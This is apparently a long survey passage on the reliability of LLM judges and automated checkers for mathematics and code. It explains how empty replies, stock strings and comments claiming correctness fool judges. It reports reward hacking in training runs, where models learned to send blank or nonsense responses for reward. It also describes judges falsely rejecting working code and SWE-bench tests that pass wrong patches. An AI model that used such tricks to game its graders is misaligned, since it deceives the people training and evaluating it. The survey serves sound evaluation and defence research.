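|---|---|---|---|---|
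| Qwen2.5-7B | No | 12.8% | 22.1% | 3.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Yes | 87.6% | 51.6% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | No | 87.6% | 78.7% | 54.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Yes | 95.5% | 81.0% | 38.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | No | 79.1% | 85.6% | 82.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | 77.9% | 42.5% | 7.9% |
| Llama-3-70B | No | 83.4% | 87.7% | 89.1% |
| Llama-3-70B | Yes | 96.7% | 82.8% | 57.4% |

When the judges reasoned first, all four judges' rates fell as the problems became harder, as the hypothesis predicts. The hypothesis also explains why reasoning made Qwen2.5-7B so much worse on GSM8K. With reasoning, the model could solve these problems, and its answer then agreed with the reference.

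The hypothesis explains immediate verdicts much less well. Llama-3-8B accepted 82% of the empty replies on AIME, though it could hardly have solved those problems, especially in a one-word response. Claude 4 Sonnet's rates rise with difficulty, which the hypothesis can explain only if Claude did not follow its instructions and started solving more often on hard problems. Judges that answer immediately may be reacting to something simpler, such as a question and a correct answer appearing together in the prompt.

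This complicates the advice to let a judge reason. In an earlier experiment, small commercial models became much more accurate when they could reason about a proposed answer, but they had no reference answer. When the prompt includes one, a judge can do all the mathematics correctly, agree with the reference, and still not check the response.

### Retraining the judge

Zhao and colleagues also trained judges to reject empty replies. They started with 160,000 graded responses that another team had used to train a judge. They had GPT-4o-mini answer 20,000 of the questions, kept only the first sentence of each answer, which rarely contains any mathematics, and labelled it as incorrect. The resulting 7B judge's false positive rate averaged 0.1% across all five collections and reached 2.9% in the worst case. It agreed with human graders on ordinary responses about as well as GPT-4o did.

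The extra examples account for only part of the improvement. The untrained Qwen2.5-7B had an average rate of 12.6%, and training on the original 160,000 responses alone reduced it to 1.1%. The extra examples mostly removed a few remaining bad cases, the worst of which had a rate of 11.5%.

A judge that rejects ten known replies may still accept others. Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, used an automated search to find hundreds more. (This is not the Li behind RobustJudge.) They looked for short strings that a model might plausibly write by itself during training, rather than the odd text that attack programs often produce. In their later, revised version of the paper, they first used a string as the whole reply and then added it to a complete but wrong solution:

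| Judge | String as the whole reply | String added to a wrong solution |
|---|---|---|
| Omni-Judge, trained to grade mathematics | 49% to 100% | 58.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 69% to 100% | 27.5% |
| Qwen and Gemma general models | 79% to 100% | At most 23% |
| Retrained judge from Zhao and colleagues | 2% to 10% | 0% |

The ranges in the middle column cover four collections of problems. They are high partly because Li, Wu and Liu count a problem as a success if any string in the pool gets a "yes", and one pool had 936 strings. The median string worked on about 30% of problems.

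The last column is more informative about mathematics. A wrong solution ends in a wrong answer, which the judge can compare with the reference, and most judges rejected such solutions most of the time. So the reference answer protected the judges to some extent, but least against empty replies, which contain no answer to compare.

Filtering out suspicious strings helped Omni-Judge much more than Qwen3-30B. Li, Wu and Liu removed every string with unusual symbols, formatting markers or words about answers and verdicts. Omni-Judge's false positive rate on strings found with other models fell from 30.4% to 1.4%. Qwen3-30B's rate fell only from 98.3% to 94.5%, because ordinary words also fooled it. One everyday word got a "yes" on 87% of GSM8K problems when it was the entire reply.

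### Collapses in training

These tests supply the strings, but a model in training has to find them. Li, Wu and Liu trained a model with half a billion parameters on 500 MATH problems, with Qwen3-30B judging its responses against reference answers. They ran the training ten times and counted a run as collapsed if the judge accepted at least 200 wrong responses out of 8,000. They then repeated the experiment with a hardened judge, a version of Qwen3-30B fine-tuned on correct answers, wrong answers and the strings they had found.

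| | Original judge | Hardened judge |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed runs on MATH | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Collapsed runs on GSM8K | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Wrong responses accepted per run on MATH | 655 | 42 |
| Share of accepted responses that were right on MATH | 52.5% | 87.9% |

The model mostly used the simplest trick, an empty response, which accounted for about 88% of the wrong responses that the original judge accepted. The hardened judge accepted 74 empty responses across all twenty runs, compared with 11,594 for the original, even though the strings used to harden it came from a search for other kinds of text. But in two of the ten hardened runs on MATH, the model still ended up writing very short responses, and its accuracy reached only 19.0%, compared with 15.4% under the original judge. Li, Wu and Liu measured that accuracy roughly, by looking for the reference answer in the response.

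A more capable model exploited the original judge less. In three runs with a 7B model, the judge accepted between 96 and 191 wrong responses, so none of the runs counted as collapsed. The larger model could earn rewards by solving problems, which may have made it less likely to drift towards empty replies.

A judge that resists a fixed set of strings can still fail when it is used in training. Li, Wu and Liu tried their strings on General-Verifier, a small model trained to compare answers, and it accepted them on fewer than 4% of the problems in every collection. Yet when they used it as the judge in training, all five runs collapsed. The trained model wrote solutions that broke off before reaching an answer, and General-Verifier made up the missing answer while grading and then approved it. Li, Wu and Liu had searched for strings that worked on other models, so they missed this weakness.

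Even the results for fixed strings depend on the set-up. Zhao and colleagues found that General-Verifier accepted one stock opening on 87% of AIME problems, but Li, Wu and Liu report a 0% acceptance rate for all ten of the same replies. The two teams probably gave the model different prompts.

### Comparing answers by program

A program can compare a final answer with the reference without a language model. A response might end with n²/2 + n/2 when the reference answer is n(n+1)/2. The two expressions are equal, and *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) uses them as an example in its instructions to a grader.

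The program first extracts the final answer, usually by looking for a box or phrase that the model has to put around it. Next it tidies the notation, for example by removing spaces, and compares the two strings. They differ, so the simplest programs would stop here and reject a correct answer. A better program turns both strings into algebraic expressions and passes them to a computer algebra system, often one called SymPy, which subtracts one from the other and simplifies:

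n(n+1)/2 − (n²/2 + n/2) = n²/2 + n/2 − n²/2 − n/2 = 0

The difference is zero, so the answers are equivalent and the program accepts the response.

Simplification can be slow, and it sometimes fails on expressions that are equal. *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026), which checks a model's algebra while the model is still writing, therefore substitutes numbers for the variables and compares the results. Both expressions above give 6 at n = 3 and 55 at n = 10. One number is not enough, because a wrong answer of n² also matches the reference at n = 1, though at n = 3 it gives 9 instead of 6. Agreement at several values is strong evidence that two expressions are equal, but it isn't a proof. If the program can't evaluate an expression or runs out of time, it has to report the result as undetermined.

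This procedure checks only the final answer in the response. Flattery and expert endorsements therefore have no effect, and an empty reply fails because there is nothing to extract. However, a lucky guess passes, and so does a right answer reached through two errors that cancel out. Machine-checked proofs, which a later section covers, are one way to check the reasoning itself.

### False rejections and false acceptances

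In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured how often such programs are wrong. They collected 8,000 answers to problems from four sets used in training and had GPT-4o label each one right or wrong. The labels agreed closely with those of two people on a sample of 1,000 answers. The researchers then ran three widely used matching programs on the answers from one strong reasoning model.

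Over 99% of the answers the programs accepted were right. But the programs accepted only about 86% of the right answers on average, and 78% on the hardest set. A program can fail to match 3 hours with 180 minutes, or an angle of 0.5π with 90°. The programs miss more right answers as models improve, because better models solve problems whose answers are longer and have more possible forms. On general science questions, the programs accepted fewer than 60% of the right answers.

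LLM judges can recover many of these answers. Huang and colleagues built a combined system in which a matching program looks at every response first and an LLM judge reviews only those that the program rejects. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B with different sources of reward and tested it on six sets of mathematics problems:

| Source of reward | Average score at its best | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
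| None (before training) | 41.0 | Not applicable |
| Matching program alone | 55.0 | None found |
| Program plus a general 1.5B reasoning model | 57.3 | None found |
| Program plus the same model trained to verify answers | 55.6 | After about 450 steps |

False rejections do some harm, since the combined system with the general 1.5B model did 2.3 points better than the program alone. But the false acceptances in the last row did more. Rewards jumped while GPT-4o's independent grading showed that fewer responses were right, and the trained model's test scores collapsed. It had learned to reply with a single symbol or a long stretch of nonsense. When a good answer is falsely rejected, the model usually has other good answers to learn from, but if a bad answer is accepted on every problem, the model can earn rewards without solving any of them.

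Before training began, the judge in the last row had looked like an improvement. It recognised 62% of the right answers that the program had missed, up from 49% before its own training, and it accepted fewer wrong answers. As with the reasoning judges for chat answers, accuracy on ordinary responses did not reliably predict how robust a judge would be as a source of reward.

The matching program in this system correctly rejects an empty reply, but this gives no protection, because every rejected reply then goes to the LLM judge, which can accept it. The judge therefore receives manipulated wrong answers as well as right answers in an unusual form.

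### Which judges resisted

Huang and colleagues tried 13 kinds of manipulation on a range of LLM judges, using 471 problems with reference answers. The table gives success rates for three of the kinds, including one they label "answer explanation":

| Judge | Empty symbols | Nonsense text | Answer explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.3% | 0.0% | 7.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 29.7% | 9.8% | 61.6% |
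| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 18.9% | 5.1% | 37.8% |
| General-Verifier | 5.9% | 18.1% | 28.5% |
| xVerify-3B | 0.2% | 0.0% | 1.1% |

The versions of Qwen specialised in mathematics were much easier to fool than the general versions of the same size, so mathematical ability alone does not protect a judge from being fooled. This may further support the self-solving hypothesis, because a model trained heavily to solve problems could be more inclined to solve one when it should be comparing answers.

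Qwen2.5-72B looks almost immune here, although it accepted 87.6% of empty replies on GSM8K in the tests by Zhao and colleagues. Whether the prompt included the question may explain part of the difference. Huang and colleagues describe adding the question as an improvement they made for judges trained to verify, which suggests that the general models may not have seen it. If so, the result would match the sharp fall Zhao and colleagues observed when they removed the question.

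According to Huang and colleagues, xVerify resists manipulation because it gives a verdict directly, without written reasoning that a manipulation could steer. An immediate verdict can't be enough on its own, since the general models tested by Zhao and colleagues also answered with one word and often failed. Training to compare answers isn't enough either, because General-Verifier, which writes out its reasoning, had that training and could still be manipulated. The judges that did best across these studies, xVerify and the two 7B judges trained on the 160,000 graded responses, had been trained to compare answers and gave immediate verdicts. With xVerify as the judge in training, the rewards stayed within 0.4 percentage points of GPT-4o's independent grading, and Huang and colleagues saw no collapse. These are only a few judges, and they also differ in other ways, so the evidence for the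 combination is promising but tentative.

### Answer matching in 2026

Matching programs still often fail on more complicated answers. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, studied problems whose answers are equations, inequalities, intervals, sets, matrices or piecewise functions. They found 168 answers on which OpenAI's o3 and Math-Verify, one of the programs Huang and colleagues had tested, gave different verdicts. Human labels matched o3's verdict in 94% of these cases. This figure doesn't measure o3's overall accuracy, because the sample excludes answers on which the two agreed, including any that both got wrong. On VerifyBench, a public test of answer checking, Zhao and colleagues found that Math-Verify was right 67% of the time and GPT-4o 94%. Neither result shows how well o3 or GPT-4o would judge a response written to mislead them.

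Developers can avoid difficult comparisons by asking for a number or a choice among options, but this makes the problem easier. When Aggarwal and colleagues removed the options from a set of multiple-choice questions, o3's score fell from 69.1% to 62.9% and Qwen3-235B's from 69.3% to 55.6%. In one example, Qwen3-235B worked backwards from the options to find the right one, but made false assumptions when it had to derive the answer itself. A program that matches letters would be correct to accept the first response, but choosing the right letter is weaker evidence that the model can do the mathematics than deriving the answer.

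Matching programs can also have bugs, which a model in training may exploit. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) put realistic bugs into checkers for mathematics, code and structured data. Simple search and learning methods then found responses that earned high rewards but were mostly wrong. The paper recommends testing a checker on many odd inputs before training, and comparing strict and lenient versions to see where their verdicts differ.

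Researchers disagree about how much a few false acceptances matter. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes two views. In one, training tolerates a fair amount of error in the checker, and any cheating was already present in the original model. In the other, training amplifies even rare false acceptances. The results in this section suggest that the kind of error matters. A judge that accepts a blank reply on half of all problems repeatedly rewards the same shortcut, whereas random mistakes favour no particular response.

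Many researchers now check answers with a matching program first and an LLM judge second. In *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026), SymPy compares the final answers, and Anthropic's Opus 5 judges the solution if that check fails or is inconclusive. Opus 5 sees the reference answer, a worked solution, and the model's solution, including any persuasive text in it. *Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics* (2026) also uses a judge to review answers that SymPy rejects, but tells it to compare the answers in the standard form that SymPy produces. If the judge sees only those forms, a writer has much less room to influence it, because most of the persuasive claims that raised scores without a reference answer would not reach it.

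## Code judged by reading alone

Whether a program works can be verified, but a judge that only reads the code has to infer the program's behaviour from the text, and some of that text doesn't affect how the program behaves.

### Text that the computer ignores

Programmers write comments for human readers, and the computer skips them. Variable names are only labels, so a program that adds up prices gets the same result whether it names the sum "total" or "x7". A function that nothing calls never runs. Except in a few unusual programs that inspect their own source, anyone can change these parts without changing what the program does.

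Code comments are worth reading because most programmers write them honestly, so they usually describe what the code is supposed to do. But a judge of correctness needs to know what the code actually does, and a program with a mistake often has an honest comment about what the programmer intended.

Code comments may not help judges much even when nobody is trying to mislead them. In *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), language models chose between a correct and an incorrect response to programming problems without running any code. Removing the comments from the programs lowered the average accuracy of 12 judges only from 70.3% to 69.3%, and Claude 4 Sonnet did slightly better without them.

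### Six changes that leave behaviour alone

Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, tested how far such text sways a judge. They took 200 problems from beginners' programming contests in each of five languages (C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go). For each problem they chose one correct and one incorrect human-submitted solution and removed the existing comments. Six judges then read the task and one program, without a reference solution or tests, reasoned in writing, and called the program correct or incorrect.

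Moon and colleagues then made six changes, one at a time. Four added comments: a two-word claim that the code is correct, a claim that an expert wrote it, a warning that a beginner wrote it, and a false description of what the code does. The other two replaced the variable names with random strings of 24 letters and inserted a function that the program never calls. The table gives the share of right verdicts on Python programs:

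| Change | GPT-4o, right programs | GPT-4o, wrong programs | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, right programs | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrong programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 63.1% | 64.2% | 80.7% |
| Claim of correctness | 92.2% | 51.0% | 82.8% | 65.3% |
| Expert author | 84.6% | 60.8% | 63.2% | 81.3% |
| Random names | 87.3% | 55.4% | 73.0% | 69.0% |
| Unused function | 77.7% | 67.2% | 60.7% | 80.2% |
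| Beginner author | 79.6% | 71.0% | 53.2% | 86.8% |
| False description | 60.5% | 82.5% | 48.7% | 85.5% |

Each figure is based on 200 programs, so small changes could be noise. But the claim that a program was correct made all six judges more likely to accept both right and wrong programs in all five languages, which is too consistent to be noise.

This claim lowered Claude's accuracy on wrong programs by 15.4 percentage points and GPT-4o's by 12.1. But Claude was stricter to begin with, and even with the claim it accepted fewer wrong programs (34.7%) than GPT-4o did without it (36.9%). The same was true in the other four languages.

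The comment also raised Claude's accuracy on correct programs by 18.6 points, so Claude's overall accuracy rose slightly. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would see no problem. In reinforcement learning, though, a model would earn more reward on average by adding the comment, whether or not its programs worked.

The expert comments had little effect, which is odd because all ten versions also included some assurance that the code was correct. Perhaps the judges treat a bare label as the record of an earlier check and a boast as advertising, but the experiment can't show whether this is the reason.

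The false description shows how heavily judges rely on comments, but it isn't manipulation in the sense used here, because it lowers the grade and no one would add it to their own program. In one example, a judge first accepted a correct program that computed a number of trips, subtracted 1 and added 5. Once the program had false comments, the judge rejected it and said the formula should have added 4 instead, which gives the same result. It made the same objection when the program contained a beginner's warning or an unused function.

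Moon and colleagues looked more closely at names and unused functions, using Gemini 2.0 Flash to judge Python programs. Adding one unused function had no consistent effect across judges and languages, but adding more made Gemini steadily more lenient towards correct programs. Adding eight made the programs more than five times as long and raised the share of incorrect programs that Gemini accepted from 36.5% to 53%.

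Random names of two or more letters also made Gemini more lenient, and longer names had a stronger effect. Moon and colleagues suggest that the judge treats long names as a sign of sophistication. Another possibility is that it finds fewer faults, real or imagined, in code it can't follow. That would explain why it also accepted more correct programs, but not why one-letter names made it stricter.

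### One program, three verdicts

One problem in the study starts with a single socket and asks for a program that prints the smallest number of power strips, each with A sockets, needed to get at least B sockets. Each strip uses one socket and adds A, for a gain of A − 1. With A = 4 and B = 10, the count goes from 1 to 4, 7 and 10, so the answer is 3.

The wrong solution handles this case correctly, but it first subtracts A from B and prints 0 if the result is negative. With 10-socket strips (A = 10) and 5 sockets needed (B = 5), it prints 0, although the house needs one strip.

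When the code contained no comments, the judge noticed this mistake and rejected the program. Its explanation was partly wrong, since it said at least one strip is always needed, which is false when the task asks for only one socket. With the two-word claim added, the judge again said the output should logically be 1, but then called the program correct. When the variables had random names, it said printing 0 was right.

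The program prints 0 for this input in all three versions. In the second, the judge found the error but ignored it. In the third, its reasoning was wrong as well. Asking for more reasoning might help with the third version but is less likely to help with the second.

### Tests that nobody runs

Programmers usually check code with test cases, each of which pairs an input with the output the program should give. Moon and colleagues asked Gemini 2.0 Flash to write at least three test cases from the task description, then gave it the program and told it to reason through the tests before reaching a verdict. Nothing ran the program. The table shows its accuracy on Python programs, with and without the claim of correctness:

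| Method | Wrong programs, no claim | Wrong programs, claim | Right programs, no claim | Right programs, claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read and reason | 63.5% | 51.8% | 79.7% | 88.1% |
| Write tests, then read and reason | 69.7% | 63.0% | 63.8% | 71.9% |

Writing tests reduced the claim's effect on incorrect programs from 11.7 to 6.7 points, but hardly changed its effect on correct ones. It helped more against the false description, which lowered accuracy on correct programs by about 3 points instead of 11. But the judge rejected many more correct programs, and its overall accuracy without manipulation fell from 71.6% to 66.8%.

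The manipulation can't affect the tests, because the judge writes them before it sees the program, but their expected outputs may still be wrong. Jiang and colleagues had judges choose which of two test cases had the right expected output, and Gemini 2.0 Flash was right 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. Their contest problems were harder than the ones Moon and colleagues used. Still, a wrong expected output would make a working program appear to fail, which may be why writing tests led to more false rejections.

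A judge that only reads code has to work out what the program prints, and comments and names can mislead it. In *CodeCrash*, Lam, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict the output of short programs for a given input. On 479 questions about human-written programs, GPT-4o was right 64.5% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 73.8%. Adding plausible but false hints as comments lowered these figures to 47.3% and 41.8%. Replacing meaningful names with neutral placeholders lowered Claude's accuracy by about 17 percentage points. The models had to answer immediately in these tests. Reasoning step by step made them more robust but did not remove the problem.

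Even if the judge predicts the output correctly, it still has to base its verdict on that prediction, which it failed to do in the power-strip example. Running the program would replace the prediction with the actual output, and a simple comparison would replace the verdict. Comments could then not affect the result, though execution has its own weaknesses, which depend on the tests.

### Judges that reject working code

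A developer might hope to avoid these problems with a stricter judge. But judges that read code often reject programs that work. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models right and wrong solutions to more than 700 programming tasks and asked whether each met its written requirement. They used three prompts: one asked only for a yes or no, another also asked for an explanation, and the longest asked for a corrected program whenever the answer was no. On MBPP, a collection of short Python tasks, the shortest and longest prompts gave these error rates:

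| Judge | Right programs rejected, yes or no only | Right programs rejected, with explanation and correction | Wrong programs accepted, yes or no only | Wrong programs accepted, with explanation and correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.9% | 87.9% | 3.7% | About 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34.7% | 39.6% | 10.3% | 7.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 58.5% | 62.3% | 6.6% | 5.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.7% | 88.2% | 3.6% | 1.9% |

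Jin and Chen call the rejection of correct programs overcorrection. Some of the rejections may be reasonable, because a short task description can allow several interpretations and the official solution follows only one. But GPT-4o rejected over twice as many correct programs when it also had to explain and fix them, and ambiguity can't account for that increase because the tasks and programs were the same.

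When the judges rejected correct programs, they were mostly wrong about what the programs did. In 48% of these false rejections, they alleged a general error in the logic, and in another 14% they invented a requirement that the task didn't contain. Claims about boundary cases and misreadings of the task made up a further 25%. Complaints about readability were rare.

Some explanations also contradicted the verdicts. Jin and Chen used GPT-4o to look for these contradictions and found 147 in Gemini's responses. In 88% of them, Gemini accepted a program while describing defects in it. The judge in the power-strip example did much the same, but here nobody had added a misleading comment.

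GPT-4o appears very strict in Jin and Chen's study, but it accepted 36.9% of the wrong Python programs that Moon and colleagues gave it. The two studies used different programs and prompts. Many of Jin and Chen's wrong programs contained a deliberately planted bug, while Moon and colleagues used real contest attempts that had failed.

Strictness doesn't protect a judge against manipulation either. In the experiment by Moon and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B accepted only 12% of correct Python programs and 5% of incorrect ones. When the programs came with a claim that they were correct, it accepted 46% of the correct ones and 28% of the incorrect ones. A judge that rejects so much working code also gives honest programmers a reason to add reassuring comments.

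Jin and Chen reduced overcorrection by running code. When a judge rejected a program and proposed a correction, they ran both versions on the benchmark's tests and some additional ones. If the original passed and the correction added nothing or broke something, they reversed the rejection. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's false rejections on HumanEval, another set of Python tasks, fell from 46.0% to 8.7%, while the share of wrong programs it accepted rose from 1.9% to 3.1%. Much of this improvement comes from already having good tests, and a developer who has them often wouldn't need the judge's opinion on correctness.

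### Newer judges

Models that reason at length before answering are much better at reading code. In *CodeJudgeBench*, Jiang and colleagues had models judge responses to three kinds of task, which were writing programs, repairing them and writing tests. Across all three, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the right response 59% of the time, Claude 4 Sonnet 80% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 82%, compared with 50% for guessing. However, the benchmark contained no deliberate manipulation.

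Thornton (2026), in *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, tested misleading comments on newer models. He wrote 100 short programs, each with one security flaw, and asked eight models to find it. He then added comments saying, for example, that a security team had approved the code. Claude Opus 4.6 found 95% of the flaws without comments and 94% with them, GPT-5.2 went from 93% to 92%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed at 92%. No model showed a statistically significant change.

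The older open models in Thornton's test also resisted the comments, so the newer judges' resistance may be due more to the task than to the age of the model. Llama 3.3 70B found 72% of the flaws without comments and 71% with them. In the test by Moon and colleagues, the claim of correctness lowered the accuracy of the closely related Llama 3.1 70B by 20 to 25 points on wrong programs. Thornton asked for a list of flaws, which directs the model to search the code, while Moon and colleagues asked whether the whole program was correct.

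The comments changed some of Llama 3.3's answers but gave an attacker no overall gain. The model missed 12 flaws it had found before and found 11 it had previously missed.

Thornton's method could also hide some successful attacks. A program scored the answers by looking for keywords, so a response that mentioned a type of flaw only to dismiss it could count as a detection. A check of 74 responses suggested that such errors were uncommon, but few of those responses involved the most elaborate comments. The test included no safe programs, so a model that reported every possible flaw would have scored perfectly. The comments were also fixed in advance, whereas *ALIBI* (2026) found that comments adapted to a particular detector could consistently suppress correct reports of vulnerabilities.

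### Readability is a different criterion

Comments and names do matter when a judge is rating whether other programmers can understand and maintain the code. The judge should then give credit for accurate comments and mark a program down for random names, unused functions or false descriptions. A bare claim that the code is correct deserves no credit here either, because it doesn't help anyone understand the program.

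Readability is also more subjective. Competent programmers disagree about how many comments a program needs, or whether one long function is clearer than four short ones, and no test can settle such disagreements. *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) reports a similar difference in earlier research, which found that LLM judges came close to human agreement on code translation but did less well on summaries of code.

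A judge may mix the two criteria even when the developer wants only one. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) attached notes about presentation, authorship and popularity to pairs of responses without changing the responses. One note advertised attractive formatting and entertaining extras. Notes of this kind lowered a GPT-based judge's accuracy at choosing the right test case from 77.5% to 62.5%, although formatting doesn't affect whether a test is right.

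A developer can ask for separate grades and show the judge only what each grade requires. For correctness, that means removing comments and any description submitted with the code. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (2026) found that misleading descriptions of proposed changes could make LLM reviewers miss known vulnerabilities, and that removing this text recovered all the relevant missed detections. In Thornton's tests, removing comments lowered DeepSeek Chat's detection rate from 93% to 89%, but its rate on the original uncommented programs was also 89%, so the drop is weak evidence that removing comments harms detection.

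Variable names are harder to deal with because they can't be deleted. Replacing them with neutral placeholders would remove misleading names, but also information that helps a model follow the code. Even random two-letter names made Gemini 2.0 Flash more likely to accept incorrect programs.

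## What running the code adds

Running the power-strip program from the previous section would expose its mistake if the tests included the house that needs 5 sockets and has 10-socket strips. The program would fail that test, whatever its comments and variable names suggested. But it would pass if the tests covered only cases it handles correctly.

### From submission to verdict

A program called a harness carries out the check. It first builds a container, which is a sealed copy of an operating system with the right version of the programming language and the libraries the code needs. It isolates the container, usually by cutting off the network and limiting time and memory. It then runs the code on each test's input and compares the output with the expected output. The code usually passes only if it passes every test.

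Harnesses check changes to large software in much the same way. SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark, uses 2,294 problems that people reported and developers fixed in 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives the report, called an issue, and the code from before the fix, then writes a patch, or set of changes to the code. As OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains, the harness applies the patch and runs two sets of tests that the model hasn't seen. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. The other already passes and should keep passing, which guards against patches that break something else.

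Persuasive comments can't affect any of these steps. The verdict can still be wrong if no test covers the input on which the program fails, a test expects the wrong output, the environment is unreliable, or the solver can read or alter the tests.

### How many tests are enough

Suppose a function gives a wrong answer on one input in 50. A random input has a 98% chance of missing the error, so the chance that n random inputs all miss it is

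P(pass) = 0.98ⁿ

| Random inputs | Chance that the faulty function passes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 98% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 50 | 36% |
| 200 | 2% |

If a function is wrong on 2% of inputs, it takes 149 random tests to bring its chance of passing them all below 5%. Rarer errors take many more tests to catch. A function that is wrong on one input in 10,000 would pass 200 random tests 98% of the time.

People who write tests rarely choose inputs at random, so the number of tests means little unless we know how they chose the inputs. A programmer who expects trouble when a strip has more sockets than the house needs can write one test for that case and catch the power-strip error every time. If the programmer doesn't think of that case, hundreds of tests on ordinary houses will miss the error.

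HumanEval, an early and widely used set of 164 Python tasks, has an average of 7.7 tests per task, according to *Enhancing LLM Code Generation* (2025). If the test inputs were random, a function that was wrong on one input in 50 would pass all of a task's tests about 86% of the time. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) introduced EvalPlus, a program that gets more inputs from a language model and by altering existing ones. EvalPlus produced about 80 times as many tests, and *Evaluating Large Language Models* (2023) reports that models' pass rates fell by 13.6% to 15.3% on average.

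EvalPlus also produced a test set 47 times smaller than the full one, with roughly 13 tests per task instead of about 600. It was about as effective, so most of the benefit came from a few well-chosen inputs.

### Wrong patches that pass

The developers who fixed each issue in SWE-bench wrote its tests to check their own fix, and had no reason to anticipate every wrong one. In 2024, OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of the tasks and kept 500 of the better ones as SWE-bench Verified. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) examined patches that three tools had written for these 500 tasks and that had passed the tests.

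The benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed along with their fix. When Wang and colleagues ran all of each project's tests, 7.8% of the passing patches failed. They then had a language model write tests to distinguish passing patches from the developers' own, and 29.6% of the patches behaved differently. Different behaviour isn't always wrong, so they inspected 77 of these patches by hand and found 28.6% certainly incorrect. They estimate that about 11% of all passing patches were wrong, which raised the tools' scores by roughly six percentage points.

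One of the wrong patches was meant to fix a geometry program that reported imaginary coordinates when there were none. The patch turned off the check in the setting where the false report appeared, so the program also began to accept coordinates that really were imaginary. None of the benchmark's tests for that issue detected the new error.

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, looked for such gaps more systematically. A language model wrote tests for relevant lines of code that the existing tests never ran. It also wrote wrong versions of the developers' fix that still passed the existing tests, then wrote tests to reject them. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 previously passing patches from the 30 highest-ranked systems. The top system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved the system to fifth place.

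In the example Yu and colleagues use to introduce their method, a patch has to hand a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The original test used a text password. A new test with a number as the password failed 25 patches that had passed. But the issue, as they summarise it, doesn't mention numeric passwords, so whether these patches are wrong depends partly on what a developer ought to anticipate.

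Stronger tests can also be too strict. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks before their main evaluation, found 53 with new tests tied to details of the developers' patch, and revised or removed those tests. If they missed any, the 19.8% includes some correct patches. That figure is well above the 11% that Wang and colleagues estimated, but the two studies used different patches and tests, so both could be about right.

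### Correct code that fails

OpenAI also found that many of the original tests were too strict. It audited 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% of the tasks had serious flaws. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests accepted only one particular implementation, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the task description didn't mention. One set of tests imported a function by a name that the issue never gave, so a patch that solved the problem failed if it didn't include a function with that name.

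OpenAI picked tasks that a good model often failed, which are likely to include flawed ones, so the 59.4% doesn't describe the whole benchmark. But it amounts to 82 tasks, so at least 16% of the 500 are flawed, well above the 5% to 10% that the research group Epoch AI had estimated.

Developers then moved to a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of these are broken too. An automated review with human supervision found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by engineers found 249. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that the company Datacurve found the benchmark's graders misjudged about a third of the attempts it reviewed. Datacurve was promoting a rival benchmark, but its figure is close to OpenAI's.

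The most thorough repair comes from Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. They used language models and 23 engineers to look for defects, and repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks:

| Main defect | Tasks | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Fault in the grading set-up or container | 247 | Rejects correct code |
| Tests require something the instructions never state | 141 | Rejects correct code |
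| Tests miss part of the change | 34 | Accepts incomplete code |
| Instructions give away the solution or the tests | 22 | Makes the task too easy |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 15 | Rejects correct code |
| Other | 21 | Varies |

Not all of these 480 tasks had produced wrong verdicts. For 223 of them, the only specific change was to the grading files, often to stop the harness from running unnecessary tests. But the repairs made a large difference to some tasks. One hidden test required a program to remove the ending ".app" from a name, which the instructions didn't mention. No system had solved that task in the earlier runs. Once the instructions included the requirement, all five systems tested solved it.

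Dan and colleagues rewrote the instructions rather than weaken the tests to fit them. They then gave the new instructions to an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the developers' patch, and used them only if the engineer's code passed the hidden tests. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the 642 tasks that remained.

Some of the grading faults were flaky, meaning the same code could pass on one run and fail on the next. For example, the harness sometimes started up to 128 test processes at once and crashed without running any tests. In 16 of the removed tasks, the list of tests to grade named a whole file, so a flaky failure anywhere in that file would fail a correct patch.

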